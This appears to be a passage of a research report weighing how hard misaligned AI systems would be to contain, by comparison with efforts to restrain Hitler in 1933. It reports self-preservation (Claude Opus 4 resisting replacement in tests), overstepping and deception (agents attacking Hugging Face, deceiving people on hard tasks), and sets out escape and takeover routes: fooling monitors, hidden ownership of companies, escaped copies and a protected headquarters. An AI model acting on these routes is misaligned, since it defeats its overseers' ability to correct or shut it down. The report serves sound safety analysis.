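Leading AI models stay in service for much less time than dictators stay in power. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* defines a retired model as one that is no longer available, so requests to it fail. The company retired Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2026, a year after the date in the model's name, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that November, after 14 months. Claude Haiku 3 lasted about 25 months. Even autocrats who did not die in office stayed for an average of seven years.

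This turnover helps restrainers because they can routinely remove a model without having to prove that it is dangerous, much as term limits let a country change its president without accusing the incumbent of wrongdoing. But companies replace models for commercial and technical reasons, so a model might stay in use for much longer if progress slowed or if customers built important services around it.

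Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model so that customers have time to switch. That is slightly longer than the 52 days between Hitler's appointment as chancellor and the Enabling Act. A misaligned model with access to its retirement date could work out how long it had left to act. People who suspected a model of having dangerous aims would therefore have good reason to retire it without notice.

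A retired model may also remain in use. OpenAI uses "shutdown" to mean that a model no longer accepts requests through its standard service for programmers, a definition that doesn't specify what happens to the weights. OpenAI had once restored GPT-4o to ChatGPT after users complained, and when it announced that the model would leave ChatGPT in February 2026, it did not change programmers' access (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that the model formally retired on 5 January 2026, but that paying users can still talk to it and it has published essays.

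Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of every publicly released model, and of models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Safety was one reason, because Claude Opus 4 had argued for its own survival in fictional tests when it faced replacement, especially by a model that did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but turned to misaligned behaviour when the test left it no other way to avoid shutdown. Anthropic hopes that models will have less cause to resist retirement if their weights are kept. It has also started interviewing models before they retire and recording their preferences, though it does not promise to act on them.

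The same reasoning applies to dictators, who have a strong reason to hold on to power if they expect prison or death after losing office. The offer of a comfortable exile can persuade some to leave. But an exiled leader may come back, and preserved weights carry a similar risk. A thief, a careless employee or a future management with different priorities could redeploy a dangerous model. Anthropic's promise may be sensible for models that it considers safe, but the decision would be much harder for a model caught pursuing dangerous aims.

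### Whether a successor keeps the same aims

Human dictators have trouble passing on their aims. Most avoid naming a successor, because an heir could gather supporters and take over early. Those who do name one cannot control what the heir does after they die. A misaligned AI system would also face a succession problem, since its developer chooses and trains the next model. If that model has different aims, the old system's project ends even if its weights survive on an encrypted disk.

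How much a system would mind being replaced depends on what it is trying to preserve. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) describes versions of five open models that learned different answers to what the word "I" refers to. Some learned that they were their weights, for example, and others that they were their goal. Each version was trained on 1,200 short dialogues that stated facts about its identity and included no wishes or plans.

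The researchers then described a plan to shut the model down and give its work to a substitute. Versions that identified with their weights approved of the plan 74 per cent of the time if the substitute was an identical copy and 18 per cent if it was an unrelated model. Versions that identified with their goal approved 95 per cent of the time if it was an identical copy. The original models approved 47 per cent of the time for a copy and 58 per cent for the unrelated model. When Hao and Ho gave the trained versions control over building a successor, they tended to make it a continuation of themselves.

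The models chose between labelled options in imagined situations, and the researchers had deliberately trained them to hold particular identities. Before that training, the models regarded an identical copy as themselves less than 1 per cent of the time. The experiment therefore does not show that ordinary models are trying to live on through their successors, but it does show that a model may be willing to be shut down either because it accepts correction or because it expects something else to carry on its aims.

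A successor can also pick up a trait from training text written by older models, even if no model tries to pass it on. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin and Ustaomeroglu, 2026) studied how a model can inherit misalignment from another model through training data that looks harmless. When the older model used as the teacher stayed the same, the choice of data affected how much misalignment the new model picked up. The teacher determined where the misalignment appeared most strongly.

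In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed a planted trait through ten generations of models. They trained a small model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out every answer that contained anything except digits, spaces and punctuation. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on what remained, had that copy write new sequences, and repeated the process. The owl-trained model mentioned owls in every test answer, the next generation in 55.6 per cent and the tenth in 21.1 per cent. The original model never mentioned them in 300 answers.

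After the first step, the rate fell by an average of about 10 per cent per generation. An aim that weakened like this would have less and less influence, but it could outlast several replacements. Tests might also miss it. When Vo and colleagues removed the standard instructions that precede each conversation, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, yet its internal activity had still shifted in the direction of the trait.

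A liking for owls is much simpler than a plan to escape control, and the conditions favoured inheritance. Every generation started from the same original model, and the researchers chose two of the three starting models because many of their answers passed the filter. In another line, the first model wrote mostly words instead of numbers, so little of its output passed the filter and the trait died out. A real successor often has a different design and learns from many sources. However, *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) cites work in which traits passed between different model families, in one case after researchers had paraphrased the whole dataset.

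Developers also try to prevent inheritance by changing how they train the next model. OpenAI found that its earlier training had sometimes rewarded the behaviour behind the July attack. After the attack, it expanded training that rewards models for stopping safely when a task is impossible, and began building exercises to teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. A new model trained on the same faulty rewards could have acquired the same habits without inheriting anything from its predecessor, so replacing a misaligned model helps only if the developer also corrects what made it misaligned.

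A model's old weights can help a developer check whether its successors have inherited a trait. Vo and colleagues built their main internal test by comparing models that had a certain trait with the original model, so they needed the models that first carried it. A developer that deleted a misaligned model to prevent its return would also lose a way to check its successors for the same trait.

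## What AI systems lack: a popular following and legal standing

Hitler had millions of supporters and, from January 1933, a lawful office, and both made him harder to remove. No AI system has either, which is the main advantage people restraining an AI system have compared with the German conservatives who tried to restrain Hitler. But other things can partly replace a following and an office.

### What a following gave Hitler

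The Nazi Party won 13.7 million votes and 230 Reichstag seats in July 1932, then 11.7 million votes and 196 seats that November. By January 1933 it had about 850,000 members. Its stormtroopers, the SA, numbered more than 400,000, while the Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men.

Hitler was useful as a partner because of his votes and dangerous to refuse because of the SA. In late 1932 Papen wanted to govern without parliament and to use the army against the Nazis and Communists if they resisted. Eugen Ott, an officer in the defence ministry, tested this plan in a war game. On 2 December he told the cabinet that the army and police could not cope with a general strike and uprisings from both sides while also guarding the Polish border. The ministers abandoned Papen, and Hindenburg, who did not want to risk a civil war, made Schleicher chancellor instead.

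Commanders also had reason to doubt that all their men would obey an order to fire on the SA. In September 1930, Hitler testified in Leipzig at the trial of three young army officers accused of spreading Nazi ideas among their colleagues.

Still, the SA was less formidable than it looked. Hindenburg signed a decree banning it in April 1932, and the stormtroopers did not revolt. The ban ended two months later because Papen wanted the Nazis to tolerate his government. Ott had also assumed in his war game that nearly everything would go wrong at once. Fear of the damage Hitler's followers would do if defied helped bring him into office, though nobody found out how much they would have done.

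### What an AI system has in place of followers

AI systems have no popular following that would march in their support, but removing one can still hurt a lot of people. Companies build products on these systems, and government offices may no longer employ the staff who used to do the same work. Some users are also fond of them.

Organisations' dependence on an AI system protects it by making it expensive to remove. Suppose 1,000 organisations each lose $1 million for every day they go without a system, and each needs 30 days to switch to another. Removing the system then costs $30 billion. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the system is dangerous, removal is worthwhile only if the harm it would prevent in that case exceeds $600 billion. If every organisation has a substitute ready and can switch in two days, the cost falls to $2 billion and the threshold to $40 billion.

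Dependence on an AI system can discourage people from restraining it even if nobody ever resists, much as the SA discouraged action against Hitler in 1932. But people who want to restrain the system can reduce that dependence in advance by arranging substitutes. The German conservatives had no comparable way to get Hitler's supporters to accept another leader, as Schleicher found when he tried to split the Nazi party.

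### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

The nearest thing to a popular movement for an AI model began in August 2025. OpenAI had released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). On 7 August, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. Some users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI brought the model back for paying customers. This took less than 24 hours according to Government Technology's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* (2026), though other accounts say it took a few days.

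Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days of that protest. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 per cent described relying on it, for example in their work. The posts came from only 381 accounts, a tiny and unusually vocal group, but OpenAI also said it had heard from paying users who needed more time to change how they worked.

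OpenAI tried again in 2026. On 29 January it announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimates that this could mean about 100,000 people. A petition to keep the model had 21,900 signatures, but OpenAI retired it on schedule. Wu counted 61,846 original posts with the hashtag between August 2025 and March 2026, from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages, and posting peaked around the retirement date.

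The campaign therefore kept GPT-4o available for about six more months. In August 2025 the model had been the default until the day OpenAI removed it, so users had no time to prepare. By February nearly all of them had moved to newer models, and OpenAI had given those models more of the warmth that people missed. Fewer users needed GPT-4o by then, so it was much easier for the company to remove.

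Advance notice probably helped too. Lai found that people who described the change in August as forced on them were more likely to protest in the language of rights, although this is a correlation in a small set of posts. Restrainers therefore face a dilemma, because a suspected model should get no warning of its retirement, but removing it suddenly is likely to anger its users.

Among the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for wanting to keep the model, 37 per cent mentioned trust or a continuing relationship with it, and 28 per cent complained that nothing else was equivalent. These shares are approximate, because Wu used another AI model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the posts.

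Some of the qualities that users loved in GPT-4o also worried its developer, OpenAI. In April 2025 the company reversed an update that had made the model too flattering, and in November a member of its technical staff publicly called the model "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. GPT-4o need not have wanted this, but a misaligned system that did want to stay in use could deliberately encourage such attachment, and experiments on persuasion suggest it would have some success.

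Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that some users tried to rebuild the model by using the access still open to programmers to train copies on its answers. That access will end on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). A copy would not be the same model, but it might pick up some of the original's traits. Devoted users could therefore bring back part of a dangerous model without obtaining its weights.

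### Sympathy for AI systems

The Nazis won 11.7 million votes in November 1932, more than 500 for each of the petition's 21,900 signatures. More people may sympathise with AI systems in general than with one retired product. In a 2023 survey by Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues at the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, 38 per cent of American adults supported legal rights for sentient AI, meaning AI that can have experiences. About one in five thought some AI systems were already sentient.

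The same survey found that 69 per cent of Americans favoured banning sentient AI. The results are three years old, and far more people use chatbots now. But sympathy for AI had little political effect in 2026. Oklahoma's House of Representatives voted 94 to 2 in March for a bill denying legal personhood to AI, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, an overview of such bills in several states, found virtually no organised opposition to them.

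An AI system may not need a large following if it has one supporter in the right job. Hitler needed hundreds of thousands of stormtroopers partly because each could do little alone. In June 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine went public with his belief that LaMDA, one of the company's language models, was sentient. He had invited a lawyer to talk with LaMDA about representing it. Google fired him the next month. Lemoine acted openly and did no damage, but an engineer who secretly felt the same way about a dangerous model might be able to copy its weights out of the company.

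### Whether dependence protects as well as loyalty

| Step of containment | What loyal followers do | What dependent users do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the danger | Dismiss or hide the evidence | Avoid looking for evidence they would rather not find |
| Decide to act | Threaten unrest or withdraw their votes | Make removal expensive |
| Carry the decision out in time | Fight, strike or disobey orders | Complain, and perhaps ask for a delay |
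| Keep the actor from returning | Organise a comeback | Ask for the system back until a substitute works |

Dependence is weakest at the third step. Once a developer has stopped a model, its customers cannot easily start it again, and most would rather look for another supplier than fight for the old one. An extremist leader's loyal soldiers, by contrast, can stop his arrest while it is happening.

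At the second step, dependence can be as strong as loyalty. In September 2008 the American insurer AIG was about to collapse. Hardly anyone outside the company felt loyal to it, but banks around the world relied on its guarantees, so the US Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion.

The rescue of AIG also shows that the people in charge of a company can be replaced even when others depend on it. In return for the loan, the government took almost 80 per cent of the company and replaced its chief executive. The banks needed AIG's guarantees and did not care who ran it. People who depend on an AI system likewise need its work done, and they may accept a different model that does it equally well. Nazi voters would not have accepted a substitute for Hitler in the same way.

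The number of users is therefore a poor measure of how well dependence protects an AI system. A model with a hundred million users may be easy to remove if it has three good competitors, but one that runs a single country's electricity grid and has no replacement may be nearly impossible to remove quickly. The grid model could be better protected than Hitler was in 1933, since the government could still have functioned without him.

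The people trying to restrain an AI system may depend on it themselves. An official deciding whether to withdraw the system might need it to read files and draft letters, whereas Papen did not need Hitler's help with either. The official might also be seeking permission from the system's customers, whom a withdrawal would inconvenience.

### What the law gave Hitler

Hitler was stateless for almost seven years after he gave up his Austrian citizenship in 1925, so he could not run for president of Germany. He needed only one of Germany's seventeen states to help him become a citizen. In February 1932 the small state of Brunswick, whose interior minister was a Nazi, appointed him to a government post that automatically made him one, and he ran against Hindenburg within weeks.

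Hitler's appointment as chancellor then gave him legal authority, which the SA could not. Police and civil servants who disliked him carried out his ministers' instructions because they came from the lawful government. Anyone who resisted was now breaking the law. The law also protected individual Nazis. Joseph Goebbels used his immunity as a member of the Reichstag to avoid libel cases. After the purge of 1934, Hitler's cabinet passed a law declaring the killings legal.

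The law helped Hitler even after his coup attempt of 1923, because the state could not imprison him for long without a trial. He used the trial to give speeches, which newspapers reported all over Germany. The court sentenced him to five years in prison in April 1924, but he was released that December.

An AI system has no right to a trial, so its developer can stop it without a charge, a judge or proof. People trying to contain the system can act on a suspicion that would never justify jailing a politician, and the system has no public platform from which to answer them. Their advantage is greatest when evidence about the system's aims is unclear, as it usually is.

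### State laws against AI personhood

Legal personhood is the capacity to have rights and duties in law. Companies have a limited form of it, so they can own property, make contracts and be liable for harm, but cannot vote. American law treats AI systems as property, and four states have passed laws denying them personhood. According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, Idaho passed its law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, and Tennessee has since followed. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts bills in twelve states altogether. The bills' supporters want to protect children and keep people accountable for harm, and some have religious reasons.

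The two-sentence Idaho law denies personhood to AI, animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects, but does not change the status of existing companies. Newer bills are more specific. Those in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin would stop AI systems from marrying, owning property, holding office in a company or bearing responsibility for harm. A Kentucky bill would also prevent people from using AI to shield themselves from criminal liability, as James (2026) reports in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

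These laws change little at present, since AI systems had no personhood to lose. They could later stop a court from recognising an AI system as a person without the legislature's consent. The Regulatory Review objects that they settle the question permanently while research on AI consciousness continues, but a legislature can repeal its own laws. Idaho and Utah have also declared embryos to be people, as *Legal Personhood of Potential People* points out, so lawmakers who refuse personhood in one case may extend it in another.

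A ban in one state also does not bind other states or countries. An AI system that wanted legal standing could seek it from a more willing government, as Hitler did when he gained German citizenship through the state of Brunswick. That government might be a small country hoping to attract AI businesses.

### How the owner's rights protect an AI system

An AI system's lack of a right to trial makes containment easier for its developer, but much less so for a government that disagrees with the developer. An AI model is valuable property, and the US Constitution does not allow the government to take property without due process and fair compensation. A company that believed its model was safe could use its money and good lawyers to go to court to keep the model running, which would give the model a hearing through its owner.

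President Harry Truman faced this problem in April 1952, when he seized most of the American steel industry to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The steel companies sued, and 55 days after the seizure the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do it. The ruling is encouraging for owners, but the case is also somewhat encouraging for those trying to restrain an AI system, because the government held the mills for most of that time. A government trying to stop a dangerous model could do a lot in 55 days, even if a court later ruled the action illegal. A law passed in advance to authorise emergency shutdowns would be safer.

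The developer's contracts also give it a reason to hesitate, because customers who have paid for a service may claim damages if it suddenly stops. A developer can protect itself by reserving the right to suspend a model for safety reasons, and it would be foolish to sell an AI service to a hospital or an army without such a clause.

### Acting through people and companies

An AI system without legal standing can still make contracts that bind the people or companies using it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every American state has adopted, two computer programs can form a contract even if no person has reviewed their actions. An AI agent with access to its user's accounts can therefore rent computers or hire contractors, and the law will treat these as the user's own actions.

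Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in 2014 that an AI system could go further and control a company with no human owners. The owners of a limited liability company, known as members, sign an operating agreement that sets out how the company makes decisions. Bayern's method works like this:

1. A person sets up a company and becomes its only member.
2. The person signs an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a certain program decides.
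3. The person resigns, which leaves the company with no members and the program in control.

The program would control a legal person without being one. The main obstacle is a rule in the model law on which many states base their own, which dissolves a company after 90 days without members. Bayern argued that an operating agreement could override this rule, since the model law does not list it among the rules that agreements cannot change. Alternatively, two companies could own each other, so that each would always have a member.

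Other legal scholars disagreed about whether this would work. Matthew Scherer argued in 2018 that Bayern had misread the statutes and that they do not allow a company to carry on indefinitely without members. Lynn LoPucki, also in 2018, thought Bayern was right and found the result alarming. LoPucki argued that companies run by algorithms would do best in crime, where they would have the greatest advantage over companies run by people. Governments often do not know who controls the companies they register, and a company facing strict rules in one place can move its registration to another.

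Scherer's objection is serious, and a judge faced with a dangerous AI system would have good reason to adopt it. But a misaligned system would hardly need Bayern's method, because it could find a person willing to own a company and follow its advice. The bills that would bar AI systems from holding company office would not prevent a human director from doing whatever the system recommended.

A harmless version of this has already happened. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in Bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on social media and had asked for money. The chatbot's creator, Andy Ayrey, kept control of the funds. If he had spent the money on himself, Truth Terminal could not have sued him.

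If an AI system relies on human owners, they can steal from it, change their minds or talk to the police, and the system cannot go to court to stop them. Police can also arrest the owners and freeze their accounts. Cryptocurrency avoids some of these problems, because anyone who knows the secret key to an account can spend what is in it, and the network does not check whether the spender is human. But the system would eventually have to buy electricity and computers from someone the police could find.

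### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over harm done by its agents. The California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). The roughly 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face are not defendants because the law does not recognise them as entities that can be sued.

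The complaint alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance, meaning an activity that interferes with the public's rights or safety. It also alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times" during testing. Bonta accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). Alabama's attorney general had already subpoenaed OpenAI in August.

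Suing the company makes sense because it chose how to test its agents and can change its methods. If developers expect to pay for the damage their systems do, they have a financial reason to contain them. A court can also order a company to end a public nuisance, and the order could require better safeguards.

But the law moves slowly compared with AI agents. Bonta sued 128 days after the agents attacked Hugging Face, and a judgment could take years. The penalties may also be small compared with what a leading AI company spends. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the maximum would be $200,000. But courts can count violations in ways that produce much larger totals, such as one for each person a company misled.

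Lawsuits could also make danger harder to notice. The state says the figure of more than 80 came from OpenAI itself. A company that sees its disclosures quoted in a complaint may disclose less next time, unless the law punishes concealment more heavily than the incidents.

### Threats and promises

People trying to restrain a politician can threaten him with disgrace, fines or prison, or offer him a lesser post or a safe retirement. The law gives them no such options with an AI system, because it has no legal rights to lose and cannot legally own anything they might give it. They can still threaten to retrain it or shut it down, but this gives the system no reason to behave well if it expects that to happen whatever it does.

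In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that people and advanced AI systems with conflicting goals could be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. The table below illustrates their argument with invented numbers. The first number in each cell is what people gain, and the second is what the AI system gains.

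| | AI system keeps the peace | AI system attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| People attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If people keep the peace, the AI system gets 5 by attacking and 3 by keeping the peace. If people attack, it gets 1 by fighting back and 0 otherwise. People face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both kept the peace.

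Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to own property, make contracts and sue people who wrong them. Humans and AI systems could then trade, and each side would lose future trade by attacking the other. Suppose trade raises the value of peace from 3 to 6 for both sides. Attacking a peaceful partner still gives 5, so each side now does better by keeping the peace as long as it expects the other to do the same. Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be switched off would do less for safety on its own, because it would not create these gains.

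One objection is that property is exactly what a misaligned system would need. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* notes that legal personhood might encourage AI systems to behave productively and safely, but might also let them accumulate resources and concentrate power. A system that could legally own data centres would no longer need a human owner who might betray it. The people trying to restrain it would have given up one of their main advantages in return for better behaviour while the system was still weak.

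The bargain also depends on how likely the system thinks it is to win. If it expected to gain 10 from a successful attack, trade worth 6 would not deter it. The rights would therefore restrain systems that were unsure of winning more than they would restrain the most dangerous ones.

Hitler's full legal standing did not make his promises to his German conservative partners reliable. On the morning of 30 January 1933, Alfred Hugenberg, the leader of the conservative German National People's Party, was still objecting to Hitler's plan for new elections. Hitler promised him that the cabinet would stay the same whatever the result. Hugenberg joined the government but was out of it by the end of June. Likewise, a contract would restrain an AI system only while people could still enforce it.

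## Weighing the features in three situations

Seven features of an AI system work against the people restraining it. Two things it lacks, a popular following and legal standing, work in their favour. That score of seven to two means little, because containment fails if any one of its four steps fails. The chance of success is a product:

P = n × d × c × k

Here n is the chance that people notice the danger, d the chance that they then decide to act, c the chance that they carry out that decision in time, and k the chance that they then keep the actor from returning.

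Because the steps multiply, how much one feature matters depends on the other steps. Speed, for example, makes no difference if the overseers were never going to act. Features also overlap, since a system that hides its aims well seldom has to argue about them. The same system can be easy to contain in one setting and nearly impossible in another.

### Four sets of invented figures

The figures in this table are invented. They are rough judgements based on the evidence on each feature, and a reasonable reader might change many of them by 0.1 or 0.2.

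| Case | Notice | Decide | Carry out | Keep out | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitler in 1933 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.19 |
| AI system on its developer's computers | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| AI system that a government or army depends on | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.07 |
| Copies running beyond the developer's reach | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.06 |

Every row is for an actor assumed to want power and have some ability to take it, so the 0.36 chance that containment holds is not a forecast for AI systems in general. If a system on its developer's computers had a 5 per cent chance of being such an actor, the chance that containment would fail would be about 3 per cent (0.05 × 0.64 ≈ 0.03).

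Hitler's figure is low almost entirely because a decision to remove him was unlikely. Papen knew the plan, and Hindenburg could have dismissed Hitler with a signature, but Hitler's voters and stormtroopers made the conservatives reluctant to break with him. The 0.8 for keeping him out allows for the chance that he would have come back again, as he did after 1923.

For a system on its developer's computers, the chance of noticing is the lowest of the three, at 0.6, because the system's aims can be hidden. The chance of deciding to stop it is 0.7. The developer can do so without holding a trial or risking a riot, but persuasion, planning and commercial pressure keep the chance from being higher. The chance of carrying out the decision is 0.95 because the developer controls the hardware, with a small allowance for the system's speed and for a stop button that fails.

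If a government or an army depends on the system, the chance of deciding to act falls to 0.3, the same as for Hitler, but the reason is reluctance to lose the service rather than fear of his followers. Problems are also harder to notice, because officials may get their information through the system and may prefer not to look for trouble. Users who want the system back lower the last figure.

Deciding to remove escaped copies is easy because hardly anyone would defend them. The estimated chance of carrying out the removal is 0.2 because there are many copies and the search has to find nearly all of them. The chance of keeping the system out afterward is no better than even, since a surviving copy does not age and could start again years later.

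### What would change the ranking

On these figures, the AI system on its developer's computers is easier to contain than Hitler was, and the other two are much harder. That first result is fragile. It would reverse if the chance of noticing fell from 0.6 to about 0.32, of deciding from 0.7 to about 0.38, of carrying out the decision to about 0.51, or of keeping the system out to about 0.49. The fall in noticing seems the most likely, because models increasingly recognise tests and need to write down less of their reasoning. Lowering all four figures by 15 per cent would also be enough, bringing the result to 0.187, just under Hitler's 0.194.

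The lead also depends heavily on the German conservatives' reluctance to act. If they had been as willing as the AI developer in the table, with a 0.7 chance of deciding to act, Hitler's figure would have been 0.45, higher than for any of the AI systems. The developer's system has a higher figure than Hitler because its restrainers are freer to act, but it is harder to contain at the other three steps taken together (0.51, against 0.65 for Hitler).

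For a system that a government depends on, only a change at the second step could by itself raise the result to match Hitler's. The chance of deciding would have to rise from 0.3 to about 0.79, which is a lot to expect of officials who would be switching off their own tools. Complete certainty at any one of the other steps would leave the result below 0.15. But a tested substitute could raise several figures at once. If it brought the last three to 0.6, 0.85 and 0.85, the result would be 0.22.

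The main difficulty with escaped copies is finding and stopping enough of them. The chance of doing so would have to roughly triple, from 0.2 to about 0.62, to match Hitler's figure. More vigilance would help little by then. Halving the chance of noticing lowers the restrainers' chance of success by 18 percentage points while the system is on its developer's computers, but by only 3 points after it has escaped.

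A system can also move from one row to another. Suppose restrainers do not know where the system will be when the danger appears, and their chance of restraining it is 0.07 if it has escaped or become indispensable. Their overall chance matches the figure for Hitler if there is a 43 per cent probability that the system is still confined to its developer's computers and nobody depends on it. Companies and governments deliberately lower that probability, because they build or buy such systems to rely on them.

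### METR's findings inside four companies

METR examined the most favourable of these AI cases in its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. It had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down.

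This supports a high figure for carrying out a shutdown. It is weaker evidence about noticing, because an investigation starts only after somebody suspects something. One of the four Claude break-ins happened in January 2026, and Anthropic did not discover it until August. A system with a plan could do a great deal in those seven months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts. Staff found them while assembling records for METR.

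METR based its conclusion on several benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. When progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

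In the most direct test of the safeguards, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Models at the time needed written reasoning for hard tasks, so METR thought they would find it very hard to fool the monitors. GPT-6 Astra can do more of its thinking without writing it down, so METR's conclusion is less reassuring than it was in May.

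METR also predicted that sturdier rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months. OpenAI's agents then attacked Hugging Face in July, although they were not preparing to survive a shutdown.

Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" in February 2026 to "low" in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In their October review, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with "low" as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or good aims.

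A verdict based on limited capabilities holds only until those capabilities grow, and it may be hard to tell when they have. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to what the model could do. It still thought Mythos 5 probably could not automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

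The 0.95 in the table therefore applies to agents that are poor at stealth and strategy. If agents improve at both, the figures for noticing and for carrying out will fall together.

### Whether numbers and ability would be enough

Some researchers expect much stronger systems soon. In the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano defined an AI takeover as AI systems being in charge, with a person trying to stop them as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano put the chance of a takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. He told an interviewer that the risk over the next year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). Christiano had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking as a private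 citizen.

Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, outlines the route Christiano had in mind. A swarm of agents inside a company gains control of the company and copies itself out. Billions of highly capable copies then take control of the infrastructure that runs on the internet, and finally overthrow the US government. In terms of the table, the system starts on its developer's computers and ends as copies beyond anyone's reach, without needing voters or a court at any point.

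Thieves could bring about a similar result. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports Christiano as saying that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the internal systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of the companies' work on algorithms. Christiano thought fixing this would take at least months and possibly a year. Until then, a developer that stopped its own dangerous model might find somebody else running a stolen copy or building an equivalent.

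Karnofsky's argument does not require superintelligence. In his Cold Takes essay, he compared AI systems to a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet. They would have no votes or rights on Earth, but could earn money, hire helpers and make threats. He expected such systems to look for a "headquarters", property held in the name of human allies where they could run servers and factories without fear of shutdown. Once the systems there could do enough damage in return, governments might hesitate to attack the site, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

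On this account, an AI system can use hired or deceived helpers in place of followers, and human owners in place of its own legal standing. Once it can retaliate, that ability protects it better than either. The account reasonably describes what a large, united population of AI systems could do, but getting to that point is the hard part. Before it has a headquarters, the system depends on helpers who can betray it and on servers whose owners can switch them off. Karnofsky expected some warning signs but doubted that people could rely on them, because revolts often go from quiet to open fighting as soon as enough people see a chance of winning.

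Karnofsky's and Christiano's arguments both depend on many AI systems acting together. Karnofsky asked readers to suppose that people consistently build systems that coordinate to overthrow them, and left the reasons for later essays. In his 2023 talk, Christiano said that one badly behaved system would generally not be a problem in a world full of AI, because other systems would oppose it or alert people. He saw a danger if the most capable systems shared the same fault, including those that did the monitoring and policing. At that time, he thought people would probably be all right even if every system trained by deep learning turned on them at once. He now expects such systems to be able to do much more, and his more recent forecasts reflect that.

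### Whether defenders could trust their own AI

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in July 2025 that people under attack from AI systems would also have AI systems of their own. He was replying to *AI 2027*, a scenario with one ending in which misaligned systems win the trust of a company and the US government, then wipe out humanity with a bioweapon. Kokotajlo (2025), who co-wrote the scenario, quotes and answers the main passages of Buterin's reply in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*.

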